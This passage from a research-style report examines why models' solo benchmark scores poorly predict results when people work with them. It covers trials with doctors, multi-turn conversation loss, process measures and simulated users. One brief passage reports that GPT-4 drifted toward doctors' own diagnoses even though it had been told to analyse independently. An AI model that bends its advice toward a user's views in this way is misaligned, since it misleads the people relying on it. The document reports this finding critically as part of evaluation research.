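People can also rely on a model too much. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two questions that all three unassisted raters got right and all three AI-assisted raters got wrong. In one, raters judged which of two chatbot replies about music and hormones a user had preferred. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had seen, while the other had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred the reply that mentioned the film, but both AI models chose the generic one, and so did the assisted raters.

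The other question was whether someone had tried to hide the real reason for a trade. The assisted raters accepted the AI's wrong answer even though they were less confident than the unassisted raters had been. The AI's confidence was also low, so a system that passes doubtful questions to a person would have passed this one on, and a person who had not seen the AI's answer would probably have got it right. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that a model can change what a person would have said, so an evaluator can't predict their joint errors simply by taking the model's solo errors and subtracting some that the person would catch.

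Conversations with a person produce some right answers and lose others. Chang and colleagues found questions that a model got right in less than 10 percent of its solo attempts but that some people answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of those conversations, the model itself gave the correct answer, apparently because the person had put the problem differently. When people tried each question first and then worked with AI, they corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers but got 10 percent of their right ones wrong. A solo test doesn't measure any of these effects. In a benchmark, someone enters the question, the model answers and that answer is final, but only 34 percent of all the conversations followed that pattern.

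### Similar models, different ways of working

If many losses occur in the exchange, organising it better should raise the team score even with the same model. Two trials with American doctors offer some evidence for this.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

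The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95 percent confidence interval, −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent.

That solo score also includes some human work. Doctors had already summarised the cases, and the researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several versions. The participants wrote their own prompts during the test. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have closed some of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation.

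A year later, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring system with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. A researcher showed the doctors how to paste the entire case into the chat, which mostly removed the problem of incomplete input. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors wrote their own answers first, then pasted them in with the case to get a second opinion. The AI also summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both.

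Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent for doctors using only conventional sources. GPT-4's solo performance was about the same as in the earlier trial, with a median of 89.5 percent. An evaluator with only the solo scores would have had no reason to expect the AI to raise doctors' scores by about 2 points in the earlier trial and 7 to 10 in this one.

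The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the workflow, because the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI. It also doesn't show which change helped, and the pasting alone may account for much of the improvement. A third of the doctors who gave their own answers first had no further conversation with the AI, yet every doctor in that third revised some answers after reading its opinion. Neither group outscored the AI alone, so the new workflow may mainly have helped doctors adopt more of the AI's correct answers.

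The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the second-opinion cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, but only 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. When the user is wrong, a model that drifts towards their opinion gives less useful advice than its solo score indicates.

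How much a model helps people also depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional sources alone. The researchers began this trial within a day of the diagnosis trial, with the same AI product and doctors from the same three institutions. The same model therefore clearly improved doctors' reasoning about management but improved their reasoning about diagnosis little or not at all.

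### Why the most accurate model may not be the best partner

A more accurate model can lead to worse results when a person works with it, even if communication between them is perfect. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) show this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* for a simple setup where a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and does the task themselves.

A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Doing the task costs the person a further λ in time and effort, and they get it right with probability a. If the AI's stated confidence is accurate and the person wants as many points as possible, they should accept a recommendation when that confidence is at least

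c = a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose a = 0.9, β = 1 and λ = 0.2. The threshold is 0.9 − 0.2/2 = 0.8, so the person accepts recommendations with at least 80 percent confidence and does the other cases themselves. Two models each make recommendations on 100 cases. Model A is right on 60 cases with 100 percent confidence and has 70 percent confidence on the other 40. Model B is right on 70 cases with 100 percent confidence and guesses on the other 30, with a 50 percent chance of being right.

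| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers alone | 60 + 28 = 88 | 70 + 15 = 85 |
| Cases the person does | 40 | 30 |
| Correct answers as a team | 60 + 36 = 96 | 70 + 27 = 97 |
| Team's points | 96 − 4 − 8 = 84 | 97 − 3 − 6 = 88 |

Model A is better alone because it does better on the hard cases. But the person doesn't trust it on those cases and redoes them, so its advantage is wasted. Model B leaves the person less to do, and the team makes fewer mistakes. For the same reason, raising a model's accuracy on hard cases from 50 to 70 percent would improve its solo score without helping this person.

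Bansal and colleagues then tried to train models that would work better with a person, using four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained two types of model on each dataset, once in the usual way and once to maximise the team's expected points. The second method lowered the model's own accuracy in all eight comparisons and raised the team's expected points in six.

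However, expected points depend on the model's own stated confidence. When the researchers scored decisions by whether they were actually right or wrong, the teams did worse in all eight cases. No people took part either, because the calculation assumes someone who follows the threshold perfectly. The mathematics proves that the most accurate model can be the wrong choice, but the experiments give little evidence of how often this happens, or that developers can reliably train a better partner.

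### Ranking models by the advice they give

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how models rank when they work alone and when they advise. The researchers tested models on seven tasks based on real work. In one version, the model produced the finished work itself. In the other, it wrote advice for a weaker worker, who then produced the work. A panel of language models used a rubric for each task to compare the results in pairs, with their origin hidden. The researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

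No person took part in the test, despite its name. The worker was also a language model, so the test measures how well one model advises another.

Across all the models, the ranking for doing the work correlated only modestly with the ranking for giving advice. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best did not give the best advice. This count alone would be weak evidence, because the top model can easily change when several score about the same.

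Advice often made the worker perform worse. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models. Only one model's advice improved the worker's average performance across all the tasks.

This is a reason not to assume that a capable model will at least do no harm as an adviser. It is unclear how far the result applies to people. A person could ignore a bad suggestion, ask what it meant or request a shorter version, whereas the worker here received a single piece of text. But people can also be tired, overconfident or in a hurry. In the medical study, which tested real people, participants with chatbots were also worse at naming conditions than those without.

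### Differences between model generations

Solo scores are still somewhat useful. A model that can't do a task at all is unlikely to give good advice about it, and models have improved so much since the first chatbots that we would expect users to benefit. The best evidence comes from two experiments that gave professionals models of very different strength.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made them 12.3 percent faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. The benefit therefore depended on the person as well as the model, but stronger models helped more on average.

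A second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8 percent, or two minutes in the first year for a 25-minute task. The estimate is uncertain, and part of the trend may reflect having any model at all rather than a newer one, because Merali counts people without AI as having a model from November 2022.

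However, the quality of the work people did with the models did not improve steadily as training computation increased, even though the quality of the models' unaided work did. Having any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Someone predicting the quality of assisted work from the solo results would have wrongly expected it to improve steadily too.

Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. That fits the shorter times but is a little puzzling given the incentives. Participants received double pay for a grade of 5 or more, and the average grade with AI was well below that, so many stopped before reaching a grade that would have earned them more. They may not have been able to tell which of the model's drafts an expert would prefer. If so, a better model would help only if its users could recognise the improvement or handed in its work unchanged.

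The interface also limited the gains. On tasks that mainly required analysis or writing, AI raised total earnings by $1.58 per minute. On tasks that also involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 per minute and could have been due to chance. The chatbots had limited access to tools, so participants had to do those steps themselves. Current agents can do many of them, so the difference might be smaller today.

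An experiment with programmers also suggests that solo scores exaggerate what users gain. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) gave 243 participants coding assistants based on models with very different benchmark scores, and found that the gaps in productivity were not proportional to the gaps in scores. Users' preferences can't replace measuring their performance, because the preferences matched how helpful users thought a model was but not necessarily how well they performed with it.

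Solo scores are therefore most useful for ruling out models that are much too weak for a job. They are a poor basis for choosing between models a few points apart, which is the choice most buyers face. In an early pilot for ChatBench, Chang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. The pilot had only 100 participants across three models. They found no significant difference in accuracy between people using the two versions, and left the smaller one out of the main study. A pilot that small could easily have missed a real difference, so a buyer would need a large trial to choose between the two models by testing them with staff.

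## Single answers and whole conversations

A test with one prompt and one answer can't show how right answers get lost as a person and a model exchange messages. Some researchers therefore use multi-turn evaluation, which covers a conversation where each message depends on the earlier ones. They have to decide who writes the user's messages and whether to score anything besides the final answer.

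### Four formats

A test can take four main formats, each closer to ordinary use than the last and usually more expensive:

- One prompt and one answer: the model gets the whole task at once and replies once.
- A scripted conversation: the evaluator writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the model replies.
- A live conversation: someone reads each reply before writing the next message. This may be a person or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play the person.
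- Repeated use over weeks: the same people use the model for many tasks, and the evaluator follows how their work changes.

A scripted conversation can show whether a model remembers an early fact, such as the cat hair in Ye and colleagues' test, but not whether it asks useful questions, because the next message is the same whatever the model asks. In a live conversation, the sales manager can answer a question about the dip in the second month. But she will then send different messages to two models, which may explain part of the difference in their scores. Evaluators would have to follow her over repeated use to find that she had stopped reading the drafts by the sixth week.

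### Why a stored transcript is an unfair test

A company with thousands of old chatbot conversations might want to test a new model on them. Suppose one is the manager's conversation, in which the old model's draft led with the dip and she replied, "That's only the hotel order. Move it to the end and cut the second paragraph."

The evaluator could keep the old model's draft in the transcript and ask the new model only for the next reply. The new model then has to repair a draft it didn't write, and gets no credit even if it would have asked about the dip at the start. Or the evaluator could send only the manager's messages and let the new model write all the replies. If its first draft never mentions the dip, her second message makes no sense, and the paragraph she asks to cut may be the new draft's best. In both cases, her later messages respond to the old model's replies.

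In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

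Some of these reversals may be due to chance. To check this, Li and colleagues reran 40 selected conversations with a small model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the replacement. The average score was 0.36 higher with the replacement, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that replacing a single reply could improve the result in 63.7 percent of 237 conversations where splitting up the task had lowered the score.

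Li and colleagues point out that the recorded messages can't show how a user would have adapted to a new model's replies. The messages are a fair test only if they don't depend on the replies, as when a user asks three unrelated questions in a row.

### Splitting a complete task over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a way to score live conversations with an answer key. They split complete tasks from existing benchmarks into small pieces of information. In one GSM8K problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers follow one at a time. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will give three hours instead of the correct five.

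The experiment worked as follows.

1. GPT-4o proposed how to split each task, and the researchers checked and edited the results. They prepared 600 tasks of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents.
2. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, saw all the pieces. In each turn it revealed at most one, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it to sound natural.
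3. Whenever the model proposed a full answer, a program scored it by the original benchmark's rule. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out.
4. The researchers repeated this ten times for each task with each of 15 models, and also gave the models the same tasks in one message.

Scores fell by an average of 39 percent when the information arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93 percent of the time from complete instructions and 46 percent from instructions split into pieces. Scores fell even though the rule in step 3 gave models several chances to be right.

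The rewording explains little of the fall, since the models kept 95 percent of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a bulleted list. Laban and colleagues also tested two models on 31 tasks and found that both did worse when the information came in just two messages, so very small pieces aren't the reason either. Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document about equally well whether they got it whole or two sentences at a time, probably because they could translate most sentences without knowing what came next.

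### Lower ability or lower reliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had become less able to do the tasks or just less consistent. For each task they used the scores S from the ten runs to calculate

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Suppose a model's summaries of the same documents mostly score between 80 and 90 when it gets the whole request at once, so its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 10. If the scores range from 35 to 85 when the request comes in pieces, aptitude falls only to 85 but unreliability rises to 50, so the user can't count on a good summary even though the model can still write one.

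On average, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable.

This conclusion depends partly on the choice of percentiles. Four of the six task types have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model succeeds in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it succeeds in only three, the 90th percentile is still 100 but the 10th is 0, so aptitude stays at 100 while unreliability rises to 100. Many people would call a fall from ten successes to three a loss of ability. The result does show that the models could often still solve the task on a good run, which supports the researchers' advice to start a new conversation when one goes badly.

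In the conversations, models proposed full answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own mistakes, which may explain why the bad runs were so bad. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not solve the problem. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on complete tasks but still around 30 on split ones.

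Laban and colleagues also tried adding a last message that restated everything the user had said. On four kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 percent. When the model got the same information in one message at the start of a new conversation, it scored 91 percent. Both messages contained all the information, so the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to the earlier conversation.

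### Results for newer models

Newer models still do worse when information arrives in pieces, but the size of the loss differs between studies. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

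Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a larger loss on the four kinds of task with right or wrong answers. GPT-5.2 scored over 90 percent on complete tasks and 48.5 percent on tasks split into pieces. The researchers had put the pieces in a logical order, so confusing order can't explain the drop.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported smaller losses across all six kinds of task:

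| Model | Points lost when the task came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o lost 19 points here but about 28 in Laban and colleagues' published scores, so differences in set-up can matter more than a new generation of models. Comparisons within one study are safer, and in this one the two newest models lost the least, which suggests real but limited progress. None of the five models was from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Grok 4.5 scored best when given the complete task in one prompt but did not have the smallest loss, so the model with the best single-prompt score isn't necessarily the one that copes best with a conversation.

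The pattern also appears outside this set of tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, even when the system could look up documents. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the second. Its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points to about 9 by the third question. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, though, and the split tasks avoid that problem by keeping the task the same.

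### Whose fault is the loss?

Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users say and what models take them to mean. They argue that bigger models can't fix it because the necessary information is missing from the conversation. To support this, they had a second model, the "mediator", rewrite the whole conversation as one clear request before the first model answered. The mediator followed a few rules drawn from earlier failures, and it raised GPT-5.2's score on split tasks from 48.5 to 72.6 percent.

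The improvement undermines their claim about missing information, because the mediator could often reconstruct the task from only the conversation and some general rules. The simulated user in this test had all the necessary facts to give, so a better model could in principle have used them. Their claim is stronger for the sales manager, who may never mention the hotel order unless someone asks.

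Training also helps. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models only on split GSM8K problems to keep a short running memory of a conversation. Accuracy in conversations improved significantly, including on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents, as we would expect from the second premise, since the split tasks still have an answer key.

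It is unclear how large the loss would be with real people. Laban and colleagues think they underestimate it, because their simulated user never changes its mind or gives up and always has the facts the model needs. But Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user also never corrects a wrong assumption. The manager would probably object as soon as a draft led with the wrong story.

### What to score besides the final answer

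Two conversations can end with the same summary but go very differently for the manager. In one, the model asks about the dip and gets the draft right within five minutes. In the other, she corrects the same mistake three times. An evaluator can distinguish them by scoring the process.

Some of this scoring can be automated. Laban and colleagues used a model to sort every reply into one of seven types, including clarifying questions and attempted answers. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), an environment for testing agents with people, scores the outcome and the process separately. Its process measures include who takes the initiative, either by directing the work or by helping the two sides understand each other.

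| What to score | A possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | The share of questions that bring out a fact the final answer needs | A simple count rewards needless questions |
| Shared understanding | How closely the person's and the model's separate descriptions of the task match | Both descriptions may leave out the same thing |
| The person's effort | Minutes spent, messages sent or words read | Some effort is worthwhile, such as a student's |
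| Recovery from error | The share of wrong drafts that lead to a right final answer | A model that makes only hard-to-spot mistakes looks worse than one that makes obvious ones |
| Room for intervention | How often the agent pauses before a choice that is hard to undo | An agent that pauses at every step is tiring to use |

### Four measures for coding agents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn several of these ideas into formulas in *Position*, a paper on why research into coding agents should include their users. Suppose the sales manager asks a coding agent to build a web page that shows quarterly sales.

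Task alignment is the similarity between what she wants and what the agent takes her to want:

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

where z_H is the task as the person intends it and z_C is the task as the agent interprets it. If she wants to exclude one-off orders and the agent plans to include them, G is lower.

Steerability measures how well the agent responds when she steps in:

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

where τ′ is the sequence of steps the agent takes after her intervention, τ* is the sequence it should have taken, and E is the average over many interventions.

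Verifiability measures how well she can judge the result:

V = E[agree(s_H, y*)]

where s_H is her verdict on the output and y* is the correct verdict, given what she wanted.

Adaptability is the agent's improvement with experience:

A = E[Perf(C_k) − Perf(C_0)]

where Perf is its performance, C_0 is the agent at the start and C_k is the same agent after k sessions. If she asks for thousands separators on Monday, an adaptable agent still uses them the following week.

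An evaluator can observe only some of the inputs.

| Measure | What the evaluator can record | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request | What the person meant, and what the agent took it to mean |
| Steerability | The intervention and the agent's next steps | The steps it should have taken |
| Verifiability | The output and the person's verdict | The correct verdict |
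| Adaptability | The agent's work before and after k sessions | A rule for scoring the work |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas require data on people's intentions, judgements and interventions, which open research projects don't yet have at scale. They suggest asking people to write down what they meant. An evaluator could also ask the agent for its interpretation, but the agent might not act on the interpretation it gives. If the manager discovers what she wants only after seeing a first version, z_H changes during the test.

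The formulas for verifiability and adaptability also assume that someone can already score the work. To calculate verifiability, an evaluator needs the right verdict to compare with the manager's. The fourth premise, that open-ended work has no common scoring rule, therefore still applies to both formulas.

Two of the measures can give misleadingly high scores. If an agent's output is correct 95 times out of 100, a user who approves everything without reading it agrees with the correct verdict 95 percent of the time, which gives a verifiability of 0.95. Evaluators can avoid this by separately reporting how many of the wrong outputs the user caught. Similarly, if an intervention should change 3 of the agent's 100 steps, an agent that ignores it may still match 97 percent of the correct sequence.

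### Quality and effort together

In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose plotting the quality of the work against the person's effort, which they call collaborative effort scaling. A good agent's curve rises quickly and keeps rising as long as the person has something useful to add.

Suppose two agents help with the board summary, and the evaluator scores the draft out of 100 after each round of feedback from the manager.

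| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Agent B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Both agents end at 80, so a test of the final product can't distinguish them. Their refinement gain, the best score minus the first draft's score, is also 30 for both. But if each round takes ten minutes, the manager has her 80-point draft after half an hour with agent A and an hour with agent B.

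She might not wait that long. Shen and colleagues define the usability drop as

D = U(round in which the person gives up) − U(last round)

where U is the quality of the work, and the person gives up after a set number of rounds without progress. Say she tolerates two. With agent B she stops after round 3 with a draft worth 50, so D = 50 − 80 = −30. With agent A she stops after round 5 with a draft worth 80, and D = 0.

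Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in a travel-planning test with two agents based on Claude 4.0 Sonnet. One had an extra planning step to decide whether to consult the user. Their quality scores were almost the same, 0.681 with the extra step and 0.680 without it. But for a user who gave up when progress stalled, the result would have been 34.9 percent worse with the extra step and 20.6 percent worse without it. With GPT-4o, involving the user did not clearly improve on an agent working alone.

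These results come from simulated users, and the researchers measured effort in rounds, although one round might mean typing "yes" and another reading a ten-page itinerary. The researchers suggest also counting how much text the person has to read. That would be closer to the actual effort but wouldn't measure how hard the text is to understand.

Less effort from the user isn't always better. Shen and colleagues describe a student who gets step-by-step answers from a chatbot, finishes the homework quickly and then does badly in later tests. A teacher wants the student to spend time thinking, whereas an employer may want the most quality for each minute of a worker's time.

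### Breaking the work into subtasks

A curve of quality against effort can show when progress stalled, but not which part of the work caused it. In *Evaluations at Work*, Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) divide a complex task into subtasks and map how they depend on each other. They demonstrate this with a financial valuation. In such a task, someone might forecast a company's sales, choose a discount rate and then calculate what the company is worth. A wrong discount rate makes the final figure wrong even if the other steps are correct, so the evaluator needs to know where in the conversation the error came from.

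Lepine and colleagues look for similar meaning, shared words and matching numbers to estimate how much of the model's output people used. They also measure how coherent the replies are, how many different subtasks come up in a single turn, and how far the information is from what the person already knows.

People who used more of the model's output generally produced better valuations. The benefit was smaller when replies were incoherent, jumped between too many subtasks or went far beyond what the person knew. Lepine and colleagues therefore warn that a model designed to volunteer new ideas may make the work worse, even though a list of good conversational habits might well include doing so.

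However, the finding is a statistical association from one task. People who already understood valuation may have asked better questions and so received more usable answers. Matching words and numbers also can't show whether the person checked an answer before copying it.

### What changes over weeks

As people get used to a model, they may learn which requests it handles badly, come to trust it too much, or lose practice at work they used to do themselves. A single session is too short to reveal these changes.

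Even within a session, few experiments let people learn. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which had found negative synergy on average. Only 10 of the studies told participants the right answer afterwards, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the reanalysis.

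Where participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, teams tended to beat the better partner alone. Teams that got explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better partner, and feedback alone made no clear difference. One plausible reading is that an explanation makes advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong, and people need to see the outcomes to learn which explanations to trust.

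The evidence for this is thin. None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), uses 370 experimental conditions, but only ten independent studies included feedback. The researchers also leave open whether the result applies to chatbots.

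If it does, learning will be easier on some tasks than on others. Someone who adds up columns can find out at once whether the model was right. The sales manager may hear only that the meeting went well, which tells her little about the second paragraph. The lack of an answer key then makes it harder both for her to become a good partner and for evaluators to score the result.

Uplift can also mislead over longer periods. Suppose she scores 60 alone and 75 with the model in the first week. Two months later she still scores 75 with it, but only 50 without it because she is out of practice. Uplift has risen from 15 to 25 points, although the summaries she writes with the model are no better. An evaluator would have to report her score alone at both times, and ideally compare her with colleagues who had worked without the model. The model should also stay the same over the two months, since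 an update could hide a decline in her own contribution.

To check for over-reliance, the evaluator could instead plant occasional errors in drafts and record how often the person catches them in the first week and in the eighth. Wang and colleagues' measure of adaptability would not detect either problem, because it tracks changes only in the agent.

### Do process measures reward pleasant conversation?

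One objection to scoring the conversation is that the board only cares about the summary. If evaluators reward clarifying questions and user satisfaction, developers may produce a pleasant assistant that asks good questions but writes a poor draft. This risk is especially high with ratings. On the satisfaction scale in *Collaborative Gym*, the top score is for an agent that communicates effectively all the time and is very helpful. A rater who enjoyed the conversation may overestimate the help, and the programmers in *The RealHumanEval* did not necessarily perform better with the assistants they preferred.

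*RealCLI* (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, deals with this by multiplying two scores:

joint score = task success × collaboration quality

Because the joint score multiplies success by collaboration, an agent that fails every task gets zero, however well it communicates. Between the extremes, though, better collaboration can make up for less success. An agent with 0.9 for success and 0.5 for collaboration has a joint score of 0.45, the same as one with 0.5 for success and 0.9 for collaboration, though most employers would not consider them equal.

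Another option is to score only the outcome, not the conversation. *AcCoRD* (2026) scores an outcome by the share of the user's preferences it satisfies, and gives zero if the outcome misses the main goal. A good question can raise the score only by bringing out a preference that improves the result. This works if the evaluator knows the preferences in advance, which is easier with a simulated user than with the manager.

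For most purposes, it makes sense to use clarifying questions and shared understanding to explain a good or bad result, but not to count them in the total. The person's time matters in itself, so a fair comparison has to include it even when two summaries are equally good. The chance to intervene can also matter in itself. If an agent is about to email the wrong figures to the whole board, the manager needs a chance to stop it, even if its previous fifty emails were fine.

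## Simulated users in place of people

Most of the multi-turn tests described so far had no person in them, because people are slow, expensive and hard to use twice on the same task. Laban and colleagues' main experiment ran 600 tasks ten times on each of 15 models, for a total of 90,000 conversations. At five minutes each, those conversations would have taken people 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A simulated user can hold many conversations at once. It also starts each one with no memory of the last, so every model can get the same customer with the same problem.

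Testing with simulated users is useful only if models that do well with them also do well with real users. Researchers have only recently begun to check this by running the same tests with people.

### How one test runs

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a test of customer service agents that many later studies use or extend. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One shop task works like this:

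1. The evaluator writes an instruction that only the simulated user sees. The user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The instruction also gives her a persona: she is in debt, sad and "very brief".
2. The simulated user makes a request and answers the agent's messages one by one. It sees the conversation but not what the agent does in the shop's database.
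3. The agent looks up the orders, follows the shop's written policy and changes the database.
4. The simulated user ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.
5. A program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told Mei the two amounts she could save.

Some evaluators also control how quickly the simulated user reveals information, as Laban and colleagues did by allowing one piece per turn.

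The check in step 5 needs a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times, examined the ones agents rarely passed, and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. This makes the outcome possible to check, but it also fixes the user's goal in advance, so a simulated sales manager could not change her mind about the summary after reading a draft.

People's judgments of success also often differ from the program's results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks. In 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the person thought the agent had succeeded. In 33 percent of those it marked as successes, the person thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. The person isn't always right, since a customer may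 not notice that the agent charged the wrong card. But the database check clearly misses some of what customers care about.

Later versions of τ-bench give the simulated user more to do. In the telecoms setting of *τ²-Bench* (2025), the user can also operate tools, as in real technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). A spoken version, τ-voice, lets evaluators set how the two sides take turns. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) extends it to control when the user interrupts an agent that is still working.

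### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. They estimate it as

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of times the agent tried the task, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

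If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 28 possible pairs of attempts, and both succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is about 0.54. Because two attempts failed, pass^8 is zero. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@2 is about 0.96. Pass@k is more useful when someone can test several programs and keep the best, but a customer gets only one attempt.

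In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25 percent. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent (0.61⁸). So it must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others rarely.

The simulated user can also cause a failure, since it words its requests differently in each run and sometimes makes mistakes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed conversations and blamed the simulated user alone for 40 percent of them. A low pass^k may therefore partly reflect how erratic the simulated user is.

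### Training on simulated conversations

In *Collaborative Gym*, a person or a simulated user works with an agent on a travel plan, a review of earlier research or a data analysis, and either side can act at any time. The simulated user is a language model that has information the agent needs. Real people use the agent through a web page. They preferred the collaborating agent's work to that of an agent working alone in 86 percent of cases for travel plans, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for research reviews. These figures exclude sessions in which the collaboration broke down and the agent delivered no result.

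Developers can also train models on simulated conversations. CollabLLM, a method that researchers from Stanford University and Microsoft published in 2025, rewards a reply based on how the conversation turns out. Suppose the sales manager asks for a board summary, and the model can write a draft immediately or ask about the dip in the second month. The training software has a simulated manager continue the conversation several times from each reply and scores the results. If the conversations that begin with a draft average 60 points and those that begin with the question average 75, training makes the question more likely. A grader who saw only the next reply might have preferred the draft because it looks like finished work.

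The model may learn to please the simulated user rather than people. CollabLLM therefore also includes a study with 201 people. Satisfaction with its model was 17.6 percent higher than with the comparison model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time.

*CollabBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to cooperative games, using simulated players with different personalities. Training raised the partner model's game scores by an average of 19.5 percent and its ratings for helpfulness, trust and empathy by 24.4 percent. But both the training and these tests used simulated players, so the model may have learned habits that suit simulated players in particular.

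### Models as each other's teammates

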